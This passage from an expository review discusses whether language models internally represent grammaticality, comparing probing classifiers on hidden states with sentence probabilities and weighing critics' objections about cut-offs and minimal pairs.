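This barely affected performance. When φ instead came from other grammatical contrasts, the classifier could no longer detect ungrammatical sentences. The separation is incomplete, because about 11 percent of the grammar classifiers also worked on the non-grammatical contrasts. The grammar classifiers succeeded on other grammatical contrasts 56 percent of the time.

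Li and Kim also checked where in a sentence the signal appears. "These dogs likes to jump", for example, goes wrong at "likes". Classifiers detected the error at such words but not just before them, when no error had yet occurred. The network therefore registers the error as it processes the sentence, without needing the whole of it.

When Li and Kim compared the two sentences of each pair, a classifier of this kind did up to 13.4 points worse than probability in small models and up to 6.9 points better in large ones. Some types of error were easier to detect from the internal states in nearly all models, and others from the probabilities. Li and Kim conclude that the two methods complement each other, and that a researcher who uses only probabilities may underestimate what a model represents. A model may give a sentence a low probability but still represent it internally as grammatical.

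As with plausibility, the classifiers need labeled examples, so part of the advantage that Wang and colleagues found may come from the extra information in the labels. Tjuatja and colleagues' fitted corrections for length and frequency would have been a stronger baseline than the average log-probability. Li and Kim note that pretraining text may include papers about grammar, possibly even the one that introduced BLiMP. They also leave open how the network computes the grammaticality signal and whether it depends on a representation of sentence structure.

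### What remains of the objection

Leivada and her co-authors infer that probabilities may not reflect any internal knowledge of grammar, because no cut-off separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The dog and ocelot table is a counterexample to that inference. No cut-off works there, even though the process that generates the sentences follows the rules except for occasional slips and makes every correct sentence 1,000 times as probable as its faulty version. This happens whenever the gap in probability between messages is larger than the drop caused by an error. On this point the reply succeeds, provided that real models resemble the simple account closely enough.

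If Hu and colleagues are right, nobody can tell from a single sentence's probability whether it is grammatical, even after the standard corrections. People can usually judge a sentence on its own. Minimal pairs avoid the problem only because a linguist has already decided which sentence is correct and matched the other to it, so they test whether a model has learned a distinction the researcher already knows about. Hu and colleagues answer that a fair test has to suit the system, as one wouldn't judge a squirrel's intelligence by whether it can solve a Rubik's cube. That justifies using pairs to test what a model has learned, but it does not show that the model can judge a single sentence as people do.

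People's judgments would not meet the demand for a clean cut-off either, since the PNAS participants disagreed with some of the labels. Even so, human ratings of single sentences agree with linguists' labels much better than sentence probabilities do.

The internal classifiers come closer to what the critics asked for, because they score sentences one at a time. Li and Kim's classifier uses a cut-off of zero for every sentence. In the five models with the strongest signals, it classified about 67 percent of English sentences correctly, counting only the contrasts where it succeeded at all. That is a little better than the 55 to 61 percent from the best cut-offs on surprisal, though the tests differ and Li and Kim didn't try to maximize accuracy.

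These studies weaken the rival explanation that models merely prefer forms common in their training text. A classifier built from deliberately improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones still recognized errors of other kinds, which a preference for common strings would not predict. But neither study shows whether a network has learned something like the rules in a linguist's grammar or only many local patterns of well-formed text.
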